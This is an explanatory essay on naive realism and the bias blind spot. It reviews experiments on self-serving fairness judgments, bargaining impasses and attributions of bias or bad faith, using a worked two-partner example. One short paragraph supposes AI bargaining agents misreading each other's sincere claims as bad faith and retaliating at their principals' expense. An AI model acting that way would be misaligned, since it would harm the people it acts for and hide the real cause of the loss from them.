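# Naive realism and the attribution of bad faith in disputes about fairness

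## What naive realism is and how it enters disputes about fairness

In social psychology, naive realism is the conviction that one sees the world as it is, and that other informed and reasonable people will therefore agree. This does little harm when people are looking at a physical object such as an oak tree. But when two people disagree about how to divide money fairly, each has to explain why the other, looking at the same facts, wants something else. The explanations that come to mind are usually unflattering: the other person has missed something, can't reason, sees only what benefits them, or knows what is fair and is pretending otherwise. The last of these is an accusation of bad faith, and it gives people who believe it a reason to punish the other person.

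### Ross and Ward's three tenets

Lee Ross, a psychologist at Stanford University, and his co-author Andrew Ward set out the theory in publications of 1995 and 1996. The thought is older. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, quote Gustav Ichheiser, who wrote in 1949 that when other people see the world differently we put it down to "some basic intellectual and moral defect" in them, and so imply that our own way of seeing is the normal one. Ross and Ward turned this into three tenets. In the first person, and in paraphrase, they are:

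1. I see objects, events and issues as they really are, and my opinions follow from what is there.
2. Other reasonable people who have the same information will see things my way, or at least they should.
3. If someone doesn't, that person has different information, is unable or unwilling to get from the evidence to a sensible conclusion, or is biased.

The three explanations in the last tenet are the ones that *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) takes from the 1996 text. They follow from the first tenet. If my reaction is simply the one the facts warrant, then the facts can't explain why someone else reacts differently, so the explanation must lie in that person. Pronin and colleagues spell out this step and add that the explanation may be a character trait, such as selfishness, as well as a bias. The reasoning is valid, but the premise is faulty,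 and it still seems true to people who know this. Ross compared the conviction to the way a stick looks bent in water even to someone who understands refraction.

None of this requires people to think of themselves as cameras. According to You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript* of a podcast interview, Ross thought that people readily admit that upbringing and experience have shaped their views. They just count their own experiences as a source of insight and other people's as a source of distortion. His interviewer brought up an example from Ross's book, former US vice president Dick Cheney's position on same-sex marriage. Some people think that having his daughter biased him, and others think that having her enlightened him, depending on where they stand themselves. (Psychologists call the tendency to see biases in others more readily than in oneself the bias blind spot.)

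In a late essay, Ross called the conviction the "illusion of personal objectivity", and the second belief changed slightly. In the summary in Daily Nous' *Lessons on Disagreement from a Psychologist of Human Error*, the belief is that I will win over anyone reasonable once I explain the facts and what they mean. People who believe this should arrive at negotiations keen to talk and soon become annoyed. Ross drew the same conclusion in a talk covered in the Harvard Law Record's *Stanford prof Lee Ross shares conflict resolution tips*. He also told his podcast interviewer that in 40 years of conflict-resolution work, in Northern Ireland, the Middle East and elsewhere, he had never met anyone who wanted to see the other side because they suspected that their own facts or reasoning were wrong. This is one man's recollection, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect from the tenets.

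Philosophers used the phrase "naive realism" before Ross did, and with a different meaning. Lieberman (2017), in *Naïve Realism*, dates their use to at least the 1880s, when it meant the view that we ought to take our perceptions at face value. On this view, a person looking at a table directly experiences the table itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* treats "naive realism" as a disparaging label for this common-sense view, which has been rejected by a large proportion of the philosophers who have considered the matter over some three and a half centuries. Ross used the term for an error that people habitually make, so Lieberman calls his meaning "almost the opposite". Ross liked to point out that people call their dogs colour-blind but never think of themselves as odour-blind. A philosopher can reject the thesis about perception and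 still be a naive realist in Ross's sense.

### Why fairness disputes invite it

Ross explained in the same interview that calling somebody a bigot feels to him the same as calling an oak tree an oak tree. Everyone agrees about the tree, but his listener may have quite a different idea of what a bigot is. The same is true of calling something "unfair".

Ana and Ben do a project together. Ana puts in 80 hours and Ben 40, and the project earns 120. Ana claims 80 because she did two-thirds of the work and thinks she should get two-thirds of the money. Ben claims 60 because they went into it as partners, and he thinks partners should split the proceeds equally. Both are sincere, but their claims add up to 140, which is 20 more than the project earned.

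A fairness ideal is a principle for dividing a gain, such as Ben's equal shares or Ana's shares in proportion to contribution. Many decent people hold each of these, and no fact about the project determines which one to apply. Ana and Ben can agree on every line of the time sheet and every payment into the bank, and the gap of 20 will remain.

There are other ideals besides these two. Suppose Ana and Ben first pay themselves a wage *w* for each hour and then split whatever is left equally. Ana gets 80*w* + (120 − 120*w*)/2 = 60 + 20*w*. If the wage is zero, she gets 60, the equal split. If the wage is 1, the wages use up all the money and she gets 80, her proportional share. A wage of one half gives her 70 and Ben 50. Every division between the two claims results from some wage, so a person with a little ingenuity can plausibly defend any of them.

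This makes disputes about fairness very prone to naive realism. When several respectable ideals are available, each party can often find one that favours it and take that ideal for fairness itself. Ana and Ben each get 20 more under their own ideal than under the other's. Each can see from these numbers how convenient the other's principle is, but people tend to overlook that their own is just as convenient. In the first study in *I AM Being Fair*, on interpersonal conflicts, participants assumed that their own view of a conflict was fair and that their likes and dislikes had not influenced it. They saw the people who disagreed with them as unfair and biased.

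The American argument over affirmative action is a much bigger dispute of this kind, in which both sides claim justice. In *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action*, Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) describe how supporters of the policy think their position rests on the evidence of unequal opportunity, while opponents attribute it to knee-jerk liberalism or group interest. Opponents think they are applying basic American values, while supporters attribute their position to racism or a wish to keep an advantage. To test how accurately people see the two sides, the researchers asked 78 Stanford undergraduates about a proposal to admit 100 extra minority students at a rich alumnus's expense. The students placed themselves on a nine-point scale from liberal to conservative and guessed where those who supported and rejected the proposal would fall. They expected a gap of 3.73 points between the two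 groups, but the actual gap was 0.59.

Only 14 of the students rejected the proposal, and all of them attended one university, so the exact size of the real gap is unreliable. The size of the error is more striking, and both sides made it. Students on each side treated an opinion about one admissions plan as a sign of a whole ideology, though their own politics were only loosely related to their opinions of the plan. Ana would make a similar mistake if she concluded from Ben's claim of 60 that he is a greedy person.

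### Uninformed, biased or in bad faith

A claim is sincere if it follows from a fairness ideal the claimant actually holds, even if self-interest helped form that ideal. Bad faith is claiming that a division is fair without believing it, to gain an advantage or do harm. Ben asks for 60 in either case, so the size of his claim can't show whether he is sincere.

Ana's most charitable explanation is that Ben is uninformed. Perhaps he doesn't know how many hours she worked, in which case she can easily tell him. *Naiver Realism* (Gehlbach, Fletcher and Robinson, 2023) quotes a passage from Ross and Ward in which the naive realist expects two people to agree once they have pooled what they know, as long as the other person is willing to listen to reason.

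Giving people information they lack sometimes changes their minds. *The illusion of information adequacy* reports an experiment in which 1,261 Americans read about a school whose water was running out and recommended whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. These half-informed readers rated their information as no less adequate than the control group rated theirs, and they were somewhat more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). Compared with the control group, support for merging was about 33 points higher among those who saw only the arguments for it and 32 points lower among those who saw only the arguments against. Some of the half-informed readers then read the missing arguments. About a third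 of them changed their minds, and the two sides combined ended up favouring the merger about as often as the control group.

So missing information does cause disagreement, and the people who lack it don't notice that it is missing. But the school in the study was made up, and nobody in the study stood to gain from either answer. Ben has also seen the time sheet. If he has read it and still wants 60, Ana needs another explanation for their disagreement.

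She may decide that Ben is biased, and that he sincerely believes in equal shares because he worked fewer hours. Or she may decide that he is acting in bad faith, and that he knows she deserves more and is using his talk of partnership as a pretext. Ross and Ward's list stops at bias, but Lieberman adds that, to the naive realist, a person who can see reality but refuses to admit it must be "deceitful". Moving from bias to bad faith has serious consequences, because she then sees Ben's position as something he is doing to her rather than as a mistake.

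Ben has the facts and reasons perfectly well from them, but he holds a different ideal. The naive realist's list of explanations doesn't include this possibility. Self-interest may have inclined him towards that ideal. If it did, Ana would be right to call him biased but wrong to call him a liar.

There is some evidence that people judge their opponents' intelligence and morality separately. In *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022) tested the American commentator Charles Krauthammer's saying that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. In their first study, 481 American liberals and conservatives estimated how many people on each side fitted six descriptions of unintelligence, such as "illogical", and six of immorality, such as "have bad intentions". A statistical model that treated unintelligence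 and immorality as separate factors fitted the answers about the opposing side much better than a model with one general factor of dislike. Participants also rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral (4.44 against 3.67 on a seven-point scale), and this held for both liberals and conservatives.

That is mildly encouraging for Ben, but the study only loosely matches his case. None of the 12 descriptions concerned whether opponents believe what they say. People could rate a sincere fanatic as very immoral even though he isn't acting in bad faith, and they might think someone who fakes a principle to win an extra 20 is rather clever. The participants were also judging millions of strangers, while Ana is judging one man who wants money she thinks is hers.

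### From a judgment to retaliation

An honest difference over 20 can grow in steps. Ana judges that 80 is fair. She feels she is just reading this off the time sheet and doesn't notice that she has chosen an ideal. She then has to explain why Ben says 60. Once he has seen the time sheet, she puts it down to greed and, after another week of emails, to pretence. Now she retaliates, meaning that she harms him in response to a perceived wrong, often at some harm to herself. For example, she might hold back the last files until he gives in, though the delay loses her money as well. Ben has only asked for what he thinks is fair, so he sees no reason for the attack. He turns to the same explanations for her behaviour and retaliates in turn.

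In *When disagreement gets ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin (2008) call this kind of loop a "bias-perception conflict spiral". It can end in an impasse, where a negotiation fails even though some agreement would have left both sides better off. If the client pays only once Ana and Ben have both signed, and they never sign, they lose 120 because of a disagreement over 20.

One step need not lead to the next. Ana may be certain that 80 is the fair figure and still accept 70 without complaint. She may think Ben is biased and like him anyway. Each step therefore needs its own evidence. Evidence that people feel objective doesn't show that they accuse others, and evidence that they accuse others doesn't show that they retaliate.

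The same steps matter for AI agents that bargain for different principals (the people or firms an agent acts for). Two such agents can have different fairness ideals because of their training or instructions, without either being dishonest. If one mistakes the other's sincere claim for bad faith and retaliates, the principals bear the loss, and they may never learn that the agents disagreed about a principle.

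## How people come to see their own fairness judgment as objective

Ana can reach her figure of 80 honestly. She knows that she put in the 80 hours, so the arguments for paying by the hour come to mind first and seem strong. She asks herself whether she is being greedy, finds no wish to cheat Ben, and concludes that 80 is simply fair. Ben can reach 60 by the same steps. There is evidence on each step, though no single experiment follows people through the whole sequence.

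### Learning which side one is on

The first experiment on this closely resembles Ana and Ben's case. As Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) describe in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people in 1979 to imagine that they and someone else had worked on a task, one for 10 hours and the other for 7, and that the person who worked 7 hours had been paid $25. People who imagined working 10 hours thought they should get $35.24 on average, while people who imagined working 7 hours thought the other person should get $30.29. Pay proportional to hours would have been $35.71, so the first group's average was close to proportional pay, while the second group's was about halfway between proportional and equal pay.

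Those hours were imaginary, and nobody had to agree on anything. Thompson and Loewenstein wanted to know whether this kind of skew makes real negotiations worse. They paired 42 business students to settle a wage dispute at a small steel firm, with one student in each pair acting for the union and one for management. Both read the same five-page case. Each then privately wrote down what wage a neutral third party would consider fair, knowing that the answer wouldn't affect their grade. They then exchanged written offers without talking. If they had no deal after two rounds, a strike began that cost both sides more each day.

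On average, the union side put the fair wage at $10.61 and the management side at $10.46. By the case's figures, that 15-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. The average strike lasted 7.4 days, which cost the union about $644,000 and management about $1.56 million. Each extra 10 cents of disagreement within a pair about the fair wage was associated with about 1.4 more days on strike.

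This is only a correlation, and people's ideas of fairness may not be causing the strikes. Quarrelsome people might both overrate their own side's case and hold out longer. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, avoided this problem by varying when people found out which side they were on. Pairs read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. They had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they didn't settle, the judge's award applied. It was $30,560, but they didn't know that.

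Some participants learned their role before they read the testimony. Others read it, guessed the judge's award, named a fair settlement, and then found out whom they represented. The design is based on the idea that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). The pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often.

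*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment with the same case, in which 26 pairs knew their roles before reading and received no help in correcting their biases. The plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than the defendants expected, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle.

These guesses about the judge are fairly good evidence that people believe their own skewed judgments. A plaintiff might have a reason to bluff the defendant, but not the experimenters, who rewarded accuracy. In the 1995 study, participants got a dollar if their guess was within $5,000 of the real award, a small sum but a tenth of the $10 the defendant had to negotiate with. The fairness figures are weaker evidence, because experimenters can't reward people for being right about what is fair. Thompson and Loewenstein end by saying that both parties in such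 disputes honestly believe they are bargaining in good faith. That fits their results, but they didn't ask their participants about it.

The effect on settlement now looks less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role first again made settlement less likely, but by much less than in the original. Their Bayesian analysis, which weighs the old and new data together, mostly favoured a model with no effect. They still call the replication a success, which seems generous because only the direction of the effect held up.

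*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found the same bias and linked it to strikes. The researchers asked both sides which other districts were comparable to their own. As Autor notes, the answers might have been strategic. Real negotiators have reasons to name districts that help their case even when they know others are more comparable, so the laboratory studies are more useful for judging whether people are sincere.

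### Weighing the evidence

It is less clear how people get from learning their role to naming a fair figure. In a second experiment by Thompson and Loewenstein, 180 people negotiated over teachers' salaries, half for the union and half for the school board. Before bargaining, the two sides' ideas of a fair salary were $355 apart. Afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked those who had read background facts about the dispute to recall as many as they could. On average, they recalled 4.18 facts that helped their own side and 3.52 that helped the other, but they didn't rate the facts for their own side as more important.

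This suggests that the bias lies in memory, but Hippel and Hoeppner found that how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role. The two results may not conflict. Thompson and Loewenstein's negotiators rated only the facts they had remembered, and they may already have forgotten the ones they considered unimportant. In the motorcycle case, the experimenters gave everyone the same 16 arguments to rate, eight for each side. Either way, Ana wouldn't notice anything odd, because she would just find that she had more good points than Ben.

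Giving both sides more facts may not help. The missing arguments changed some minds in the school-merger experiment, but those readers weren't on either side. In the salary dispute, a separate group of 28 readers judged the background facts to be balanced. Union negotiators who had read them still thought a fair salary was higher than those who hadn't ($25,273 against $25,122). The school board's figure didn't change reliably. Pairs with the background facts were also about half as likely to settle on the even split of $25,000 (22% against 43%). Thompson and Loewenstein conclude that information can make a dispute worse. Their data support this only in part, because the facts had no direct effect on how long the strikes lasted.

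People quickly come to favor the side they are assigned. In Spamann (2019), *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, law students were randomly assigned roles in a mock Supreme Court case and predicted the outcome before the argument. More than half of those representing the petitioner (the party bringing the appeal) predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with under 20% of those representing the other side. Students assigned to be judges fell in between. The gap was wider among students who received their role 30 minutes before the argument than among those who had five days with it. Reminding students that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy does made no difference.

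Wanting to be fair doesn't make people impartial either. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which people investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. The researchers told everyone to be fair and objective, but the participants' judgments still leaned towards the side they had been given.

### Looking inward and finding nothing

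Suppose Ana suspects some of this and checks herself for bias. Pronin and colleagues explain why she usually won't find any. People can report their thoughts quite accurately, but they are mostly unaware of the processes that bias their judgments. When Ana looks inward, she finds reasons that seem good to her. She may even remember conceding a point to Ben that she would have preferred to reject. She accepts that she has been biased in the past and will be again, but she can't find any bias in this particular judgment, which she would change if she did.

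She can't do the same for Ben. If he says he has searched his conscience and is being fair, she treats this as a claim that may or may not be true, and judges him by what she can observe and her general ideas about what biases people. Ben worked fewer hours, and he wants a rule that ignores hours. Because Ana judges herself by introspection and Ben by his behaviour, she sees only Ben's bias, even if she is equally biased. Pronin and colleagues call her trust in her own introspection the "introspection illusion" and think it is a major cause of the bias blind spot.

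In an earlier study, Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight well-known biases to Stanford students, including letting self-interest affect one's view of the greater good. The students rated themselves as less prone to these biases than the average American.

This doesn't show who is wrong, since the students might have been right about the average American. A study by Epley and Dunning is more informative because it compared predictions with behaviour. Participants predicted whether they and other students would buy flowers for a campus charity. They expected self-interest to matter a lot for other students and very little for themselves, and they were roughly right about the others but wrong about themselves. People can misjudge others too. Miller and Ratner's participants overestimated how much money would influence blood donors. But the blind spot can cause trouble even if Ana judges Ben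 correctly. She may be right that his interests shaped his view, but wrong to think that hers didn't shape her own.

People may fail to correct for this bias even when warned about it. In the second study of *I AM Being Fair*, Cynthia Frantz got participants to favour people they liked, and they still reported that liking hadn't influenced them. In the third, she explained this bias to participants and asked them to correct for it. They didn't, even though the set-up put heavy pressure on them to show some correction.

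Warning disputants about self-serving bias did no better in the motorcycle case. Babcock and colleagues report that it reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations. Listing the weaknesses in one's own case worked much better. The warned disputants expected their counterpart to show the bias but seemed to think they were immune. A warning may even make matters worse, because it gives Ana a respectable psychological theory to use against Ben.

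According to the Association for Psychological Science, researchers around the world have replicated the bias blind spot for more than 50 biases. Pronin and Hazel write in *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* (2023) that it begins in childhood and appears across cultures.

The cause of the bias blind spot is more open to dispute. Pronin and Hazel attribute it partly to introspection and partly to self-esteem, since people like to think well of themselves. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested the introspection account against two others. According to one, the people who show the strongest blind spot really are less biased than others. According to the other, the blind spot arises from conversational processes, such as how participants interpret the questions. If those processes fully explained the blind spot, questionnaires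 would exaggerate it. The flower study would be harder to explain this way, because the participants' own behaviour contradicted what they had said about themselves.

### Why disagreement comes as a surprise

Ana has now checked her slanted judgment and found nothing wrong with it. She is also likely to overestimate how many people share it. The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who hold a view to give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who hold the opposite view. The effect is relative, so someone who correctly believes that they are in a minority can still show it.

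Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named the false consensus effect in 1977. In their best-known experiment, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would also agree, while those who refused estimated that only 33% would.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that projecting one's own view onto others can be sound statistics. Suppose Ana starts out considering every percentage of support for proportional shares equally likely. Her own view is a sample of one. By Laplace's rule of succession, if *k* out of *n* people so far have favoured something, the chance that the next person will is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ana favours proportional shares, so she should put the chance that the next person does too at (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two-thirds. Ben doesn't favour them, so he should put that chance at (0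 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one-third. Neither has made a mistake, yet their estimates differ by 33 points, more than the 29-point gap between the students in the sandwich-board experiment.

This defence works only when people know little about what others think. If Ana had already heard from 100 people who were evenly split, adding her own view should move her estimate by only about half a percentage point. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that people who had information about others' answers still gave their own too much weight. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel found in 2000 that the excess disappeared when they paid people for accuracy and showed them a representative sample of other people's choices. So people seem able to avoid the error when they have good evidence and a reason to use it, but in most negotiations nobody provides such a sample.

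Some of Ana's surprise at Ben's claim is therefore reasonable, because she had grounds to expect agreement two times out of three. But Ben's view is also an observation, so with one person on each side, her estimate should fall to (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or one half, and she should start to think that people simply differ about this. This requires her to treat her own view as one opinion among many. If she thinks she is just reading the answer off the time sheet, she will take Ben's 60 as evidence about Ben rather than about what people find fair.

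## How people explain a counterpart who disagrees, and when suspicion is justified

Once Ana takes Ben's 60 as evidence about Ben, she has to decide whether he is biased but sincere, or acting in bad faith. Psychologists have a lot of evidence that people think their opponents are biased, and much less that they think them insincere. Most of this evidence comes from studies of politics, in which participants judged strangers and had no money at stake.

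### Overestimating the gap

*Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) compared how far apart two camps were with how far apart they thought they were. In its first study, conducted in the summer of 1989, 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups read six short stories about women who decided to have an abortion. They rated their sympathy for each woman and then guessed how typical members of each side would answer. Pro-choice participants were more sympathetic by 2.0 points on average, but they had expected a gap of 3.3 points, and pro-life participants had expected 3.7. Pro-life participants felt more sympathy than either side, including their own, had predicted.

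In the second study, students read a one-page summary of a real case, the death of Michael Griffith. In 1986 a car hit Griffith, a young black man, as he tried to escape from a group of white pursuers in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York. The students judged how true various statements about the case were, for example that the pursuers had deliberately chased Griffith into the traffic. The researchers converted the answers into a score from 0 (as hostile as possible to the victim) to 100 (as hostile as possible to the pursuers). The 23 liberals averaged 63 and the 20 conservatives 54, a gap of 9 points. Both groups had expected a gap of about 36. Every conservative was less one-sided than conservatives had expected the average conservative to be.

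Sixteen political neutrals did no better, expecting a gap of 41. So the error can't come only from disliking the other side, and a neutral mediator between Ana and Ben could make the same error.

People's tendency to overestimate how far their opponents' views are from their own seems at odds with the false consensus effect, in which they overestimate how many others share their view. Robinson and colleagues think both errors come from naive realism. In their view, people expect anyone reasonable to see what they see, but they don't expect partisans to be reasonable. They know that the other side sees things differently, but they attribute this to its ideology.

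The students' ratings of what had influenced their own and others' judgments of the Howard Beach case support this. On a seven-point scale, conservatives rated the influence of political ideology at 3.7 for themselves and 5.7 for liberals. Liberals rated it at 4.2 for themselves and 5.5 for conservatives. Both groups rated their allies almost as high as their opponents, with conservatives giving other conservatives 5.4 and liberals giving other liberals 5.1.

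These are attributions of bias. Participants thought ideology had influenced each side more than its members reported about themselves, but nobody asked them whether those members were hiding their reasons or didn't know them.

The samples were small and came from one university. The researchers also admit that some students may have pictured a model partisan even though the instructions asked for an average. People didn't always exaggerate the gap between the two sides. In another group of students, 12% of the pro-choice students and 57% of the pro-life students agreed that most unwanted babies would find adoptive parents if the law restricted abortion. Both sides slightly underestimated that gap.

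### Selfish, misinformed or dishonest

In a study published in 2005, the social psychologist Glenn Reeder and his colleagues asked pro-war and anti-war Americans to describe the motives of people on each side. According to press coverage quoted in *None Evil or All Evil?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, both groups thought that people who agreed with them acted on principle and that people who disagreed acted out of narrow self-interest. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne and the psychologist Peter Ditto report in *Hanlon's Razor* (2021) that this tendency was strongest among those most involved in the issue.

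"Self-interest" can mean either bias or bad faith, and Reeder's participants seem to have suspected both. They were wary of hidden motives, which suggests they suspected pretence, but they also tended to doubt that their opponents knew their own motives. A person unaware of his own motives may be badly biased, but he can't be using a principle as a pretext. So this study isn't proof that people accuse their opponents of lying.

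*The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election* (Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross, 2020) reports a survey of 870 people taken just before the first debate between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Participants rated how strongly each of seven influences had shaped the views of the average Trump supporter and the average Clinton supporter. Three influences were good: careful consideration, knowledge of facts and history, and concern for the country. Four were bad: biased media coverage, misinformation, propaganda and self-interest. The researchers subtracted the average rating of the bad influences from the average rating of the good ones. Trump and Clinton supporters gave their own side a score of +1.24 and the other side −3.00.

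The difference was larger among committed supporters, much as in Reeder's study. It was 2.08 standard deviations among very strong supporters and 0.99 among those who leaned towards a candidate.

Of the seven influences, self-interest showed the smallest difference between how voters rated their opponents and how they rated their own side. Trump supporters rated its influence on Clinton supporters 0.90 points higher than on their own side, and Clinton supporters rated its influence on Trump supporters 1.22 points higher. For misinformation, both differences were about 2.4 points. So these voters mostly thought that their opponents believed falsehoods. This agrees with Hartman and colleagues' finding that people think their political opponents are more stupid than evil.

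But Trump and Clinton supporters also doubted each other's honesty. On a seven-point scale, Trump supporters rated their own side's honesty at 4.96 and Clinton supporters' at 2.84. Clinton supporters rated their own side at 4.53 and Trump supporters at 3.03. Of the study's measures, this is the closest to an attribution of bad faith, but it isn't a very close one, because someone may think that a neighbour cheats on his taxes and still believe that he means what he says about immigration.

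A minority judged the other side much more harshly. Two days before the election, Schwalbe and colleagues had another 1,715 people read a blog post supporting one of the candidates and judge its author. Among Clinton supporters, 13.4% called the average Trump supporter very or extremely evil, and 17.5% of Trump supporters said the same of the average Clinton supporter. About 15% on each side thought the other side's supporters were very or extremely likely to commit deadly acts of terrorism.

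Participants who saw their own side's author as more objective, or the other side's as less objective, were somewhat more likely to hold these views. The correlations were weak (0.20 for both evil and terrorism) and were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' ratings of the author's character. It seems that people who think badly of their opponents' reasoning also tend to think badly of their character, but this study can't show which comes first.

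In the first survey, people who saw a larger difference in objectivity before the debates said 24 days later that they would be more upset if their child married someone from the other party. This held even after the researchers controlled for how strongly people supported their candidate and how they rated each side's character. The researchers note that the data are still correlational, and that in many disagreements one side really does have the better evidence.

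Adam Waytz and two co-authors (2014) studied attributions of ill will, which are close to attributions of bias or bad faith (insincerity) but distinct from both. They asked 285 Democrats and Republicans how much love and hate motivated either their own party or the other party in a conflict. Ballantyne and Ditto summarise this research as showing that people think their own group acts more from love than hate, and that other groups act more from hate than love.

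In *You can't handle the truth!*, Dorison and Minson (2022) found that people also misread their opponents' feelings. In four studies with 1,707 participants, people who disagreed about deeply held views overestimated how threatened their counterparts felt, which made them more confident that they could persuade those counterparts. Naive realism statistically accounted for the error. Ana might read Ben's short emails as a sign that he knows he is losing the argument.

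None of these people were dividing money with anyone, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to Ana. She knows Ben personally, which should count in his favour, but every extra unit he claims comes out of her share, so self-interest may be the first explanation she thinks of. The quarrel can also get worse without her thinking he is lying, because the conflict spiral Kennedy and Pronin describe can start with perceived bias alone.

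### Expecting the worst motive

Ben might want equal shares both because he believes in partnership and because he would get 20 more. Ana has to guess which reason matters more to him. In *The worst-motive fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) tested whether people in Ana's position assume the worse reason is the main one.

In one story, a politician plans to hire an engineer she knows, both to help him after he lost his job and to have him send her opponent's supporters misleading messages so that they go to vote on the wrong day. The engineer refuses to send the messages. She can now either give him ordinary maintenance work or hire a hacker who is happy to mislead the voters. Participants predicted which she would do, said which they would do themselves, and rated each motive from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good).

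In the experiment, which used four stories, the 323 participants tended to expect the characters to act on whichever motive the participants rated as worse. This held after the researchers controlled for how extreme each motive was. They did so because people also expect a more extreme motive to win over a milder one, such as ending world hunger over mildly annoying a colleague. Participants also expected the characters to behave worse than they would themselves.

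At the journal editor's suggestion, Walmsley and O'Madagain repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and 967 people, using the original four stories and eight new ones. Participants again expected characters to act on their worst motive in the original stories, but not in the new ones, so the effect may depend on something peculiar to the first four. Participants also again expected the characters to be more likely than themselves to do what the participants considered morally bad, so this finding is better supported.

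It is also doubtful whether the original effect is a fallacy. In another of the stories, a man must choose between taking the bus to buy his friend a present and taking the train to rob a pensioner. Many people buy presents for their friends, but very few plan to rob pensioners, so readers learn much more about him from the robbery plan, and it is quite sensible to expect him to go through with it. Walmsley and O'Madagain foresee this objection and reply that readers know about his good motive too. This doesn't answer the objection, because the bad motive is more informative. The characters are also invented, so there is no correct answer against which to judge the participants' answers.

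The study measured what people expect others to do, as a sign of what they think the others' main motive is. None of its characters claims that anything is fair, so the study can't show whether Ana would think Ben's talk of partnership was a pretext.

### When suspicion grows

Ana began to suspect Ben of pretending only after another week of emails. Kramer (1994), in *The Sinister Attribution Error*, describes how this can happen. He calls distrust rational if it rests on a history of dealings with the person, and irrational if it doesn't depend on one. The sinister attribution error is to read malevolent, personal motives into other people's actions without enough evidence. Kramer thinks people are especially prone to it when they feel watched and judged, and when they brood over other people's motives.

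In his first study, 204 business students imagined eight situations in which a fellow student might have let them down, and rated how likely a personal explanation and an innocent one were for each. First-year students, who reported feeling more self-conscious, were more inclined to take things personally, especially when the other student was in the second year. But every group still thought the innocent explanation was more likely.

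In the second study, students played for real money. They sat in a dark room and watched a dot of light on a screen. Each had a joystick and believed that five others were playing. As long as the dot stayed in the centre, everyone would earn one cent a second. Anyone who pulled it into their own part of the screen would earn 1.5 cents a second, and the others would get only half a cent. The joysticks did nothing and the dot never moved, but a still point of light in the dark seems to drift because of the viewer's eye movements.

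Kramer told half of the 56 students that a camera was filming their reactions. During a break, he asked half of them to write about the other players' motives and the rest to write about their experience with computers. At the end, they estimated how many times they had seen someone cheat:

| | Wrote about computers | Wrote about others' motives |
|---|---|---|
| Not filmed | 35 | 64 |
| Filmed | 53 | 58 |

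Students who had written about the others' motives were also more confident in their judgments.

All these accusations were false, but no one could establish that a judgment about the motives of Trump or Clinton voters was false. Still, it wasn't foolish to suspect someone, because the experimenter had told the students that the joysticks moved the dot, and it appeared to move. He had also told them that it would sometimes drift by itself, so they had an innocent explanation. The differences between the groups are more revealing, because everyone was looking at the same motionless dot. Each group had only 14 students, though, so the exact figures are unreliable.

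Kramer's students were accusing each other of taking money, which is closer to Ana's case than a judgment about voters is. But nobody in the experiment defended a principle, so nobody could be accused of faking one. If the result carries over, Ana could spend a week going over Ben's emails and end up more suspicious and more certain without learning anything new. Kramer suggests that in a relationship that is already trusting, brooding might instead make people trust each other too much.

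### When the inference is sound

Suspicion is sometimes justified. Some people claim whatever benefits them most and call it fair, and if Ben were one of them, he would probably ask for 60. Ana can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how suspicious his claim should make her. The figures here are illustrative.

Suppose that 20 out of every 100 partners in Ben's position would act in bad faith. Equal shares would pay them more, so 90% of them, or 18, claim equal shares. The other 80 partners are sincere. Suppose half of them, or 40, also claim equal shares because they think equal shares are fair. That makes 58 partners who claim equal shares, and 18 of them are bluffing:

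P(bad faith | claims equal shares) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31

Ben's claim should therefore raise Ana's suspicion from 20% to 31%. He is still more likely to be sincere than not.

But Ana thinks the time sheet settles the question, so she assumes that only 5% of sincere partners, or 4 of the 80, would claim equal shares. She therefore expects 22 partners to make Ben's claim, 18 of them bluffing, which puts the probability of bad faith at 18/22, or 0.82. Her mistake is to underestimate how often sincere people disagree with her. Her reasoning is otherwise sound, and she isn't unusually cynical, since she still thinks that four partners in five are sincere. If she accused everyone who claimed equal shares, she would expect to wrong one sincere partner in 20, but her actual false accusation rate would be one in two.

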